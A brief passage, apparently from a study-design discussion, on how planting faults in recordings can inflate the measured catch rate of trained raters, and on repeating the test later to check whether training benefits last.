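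Planting faults makes them more common, which should help raters notice them. The measured catch rate may therefore be higher than the rate in ordinary work, unless the team plants faults only rarely. The team could also repeat the test with new recordings a few months later to find out whether the benefits of training have lasted.
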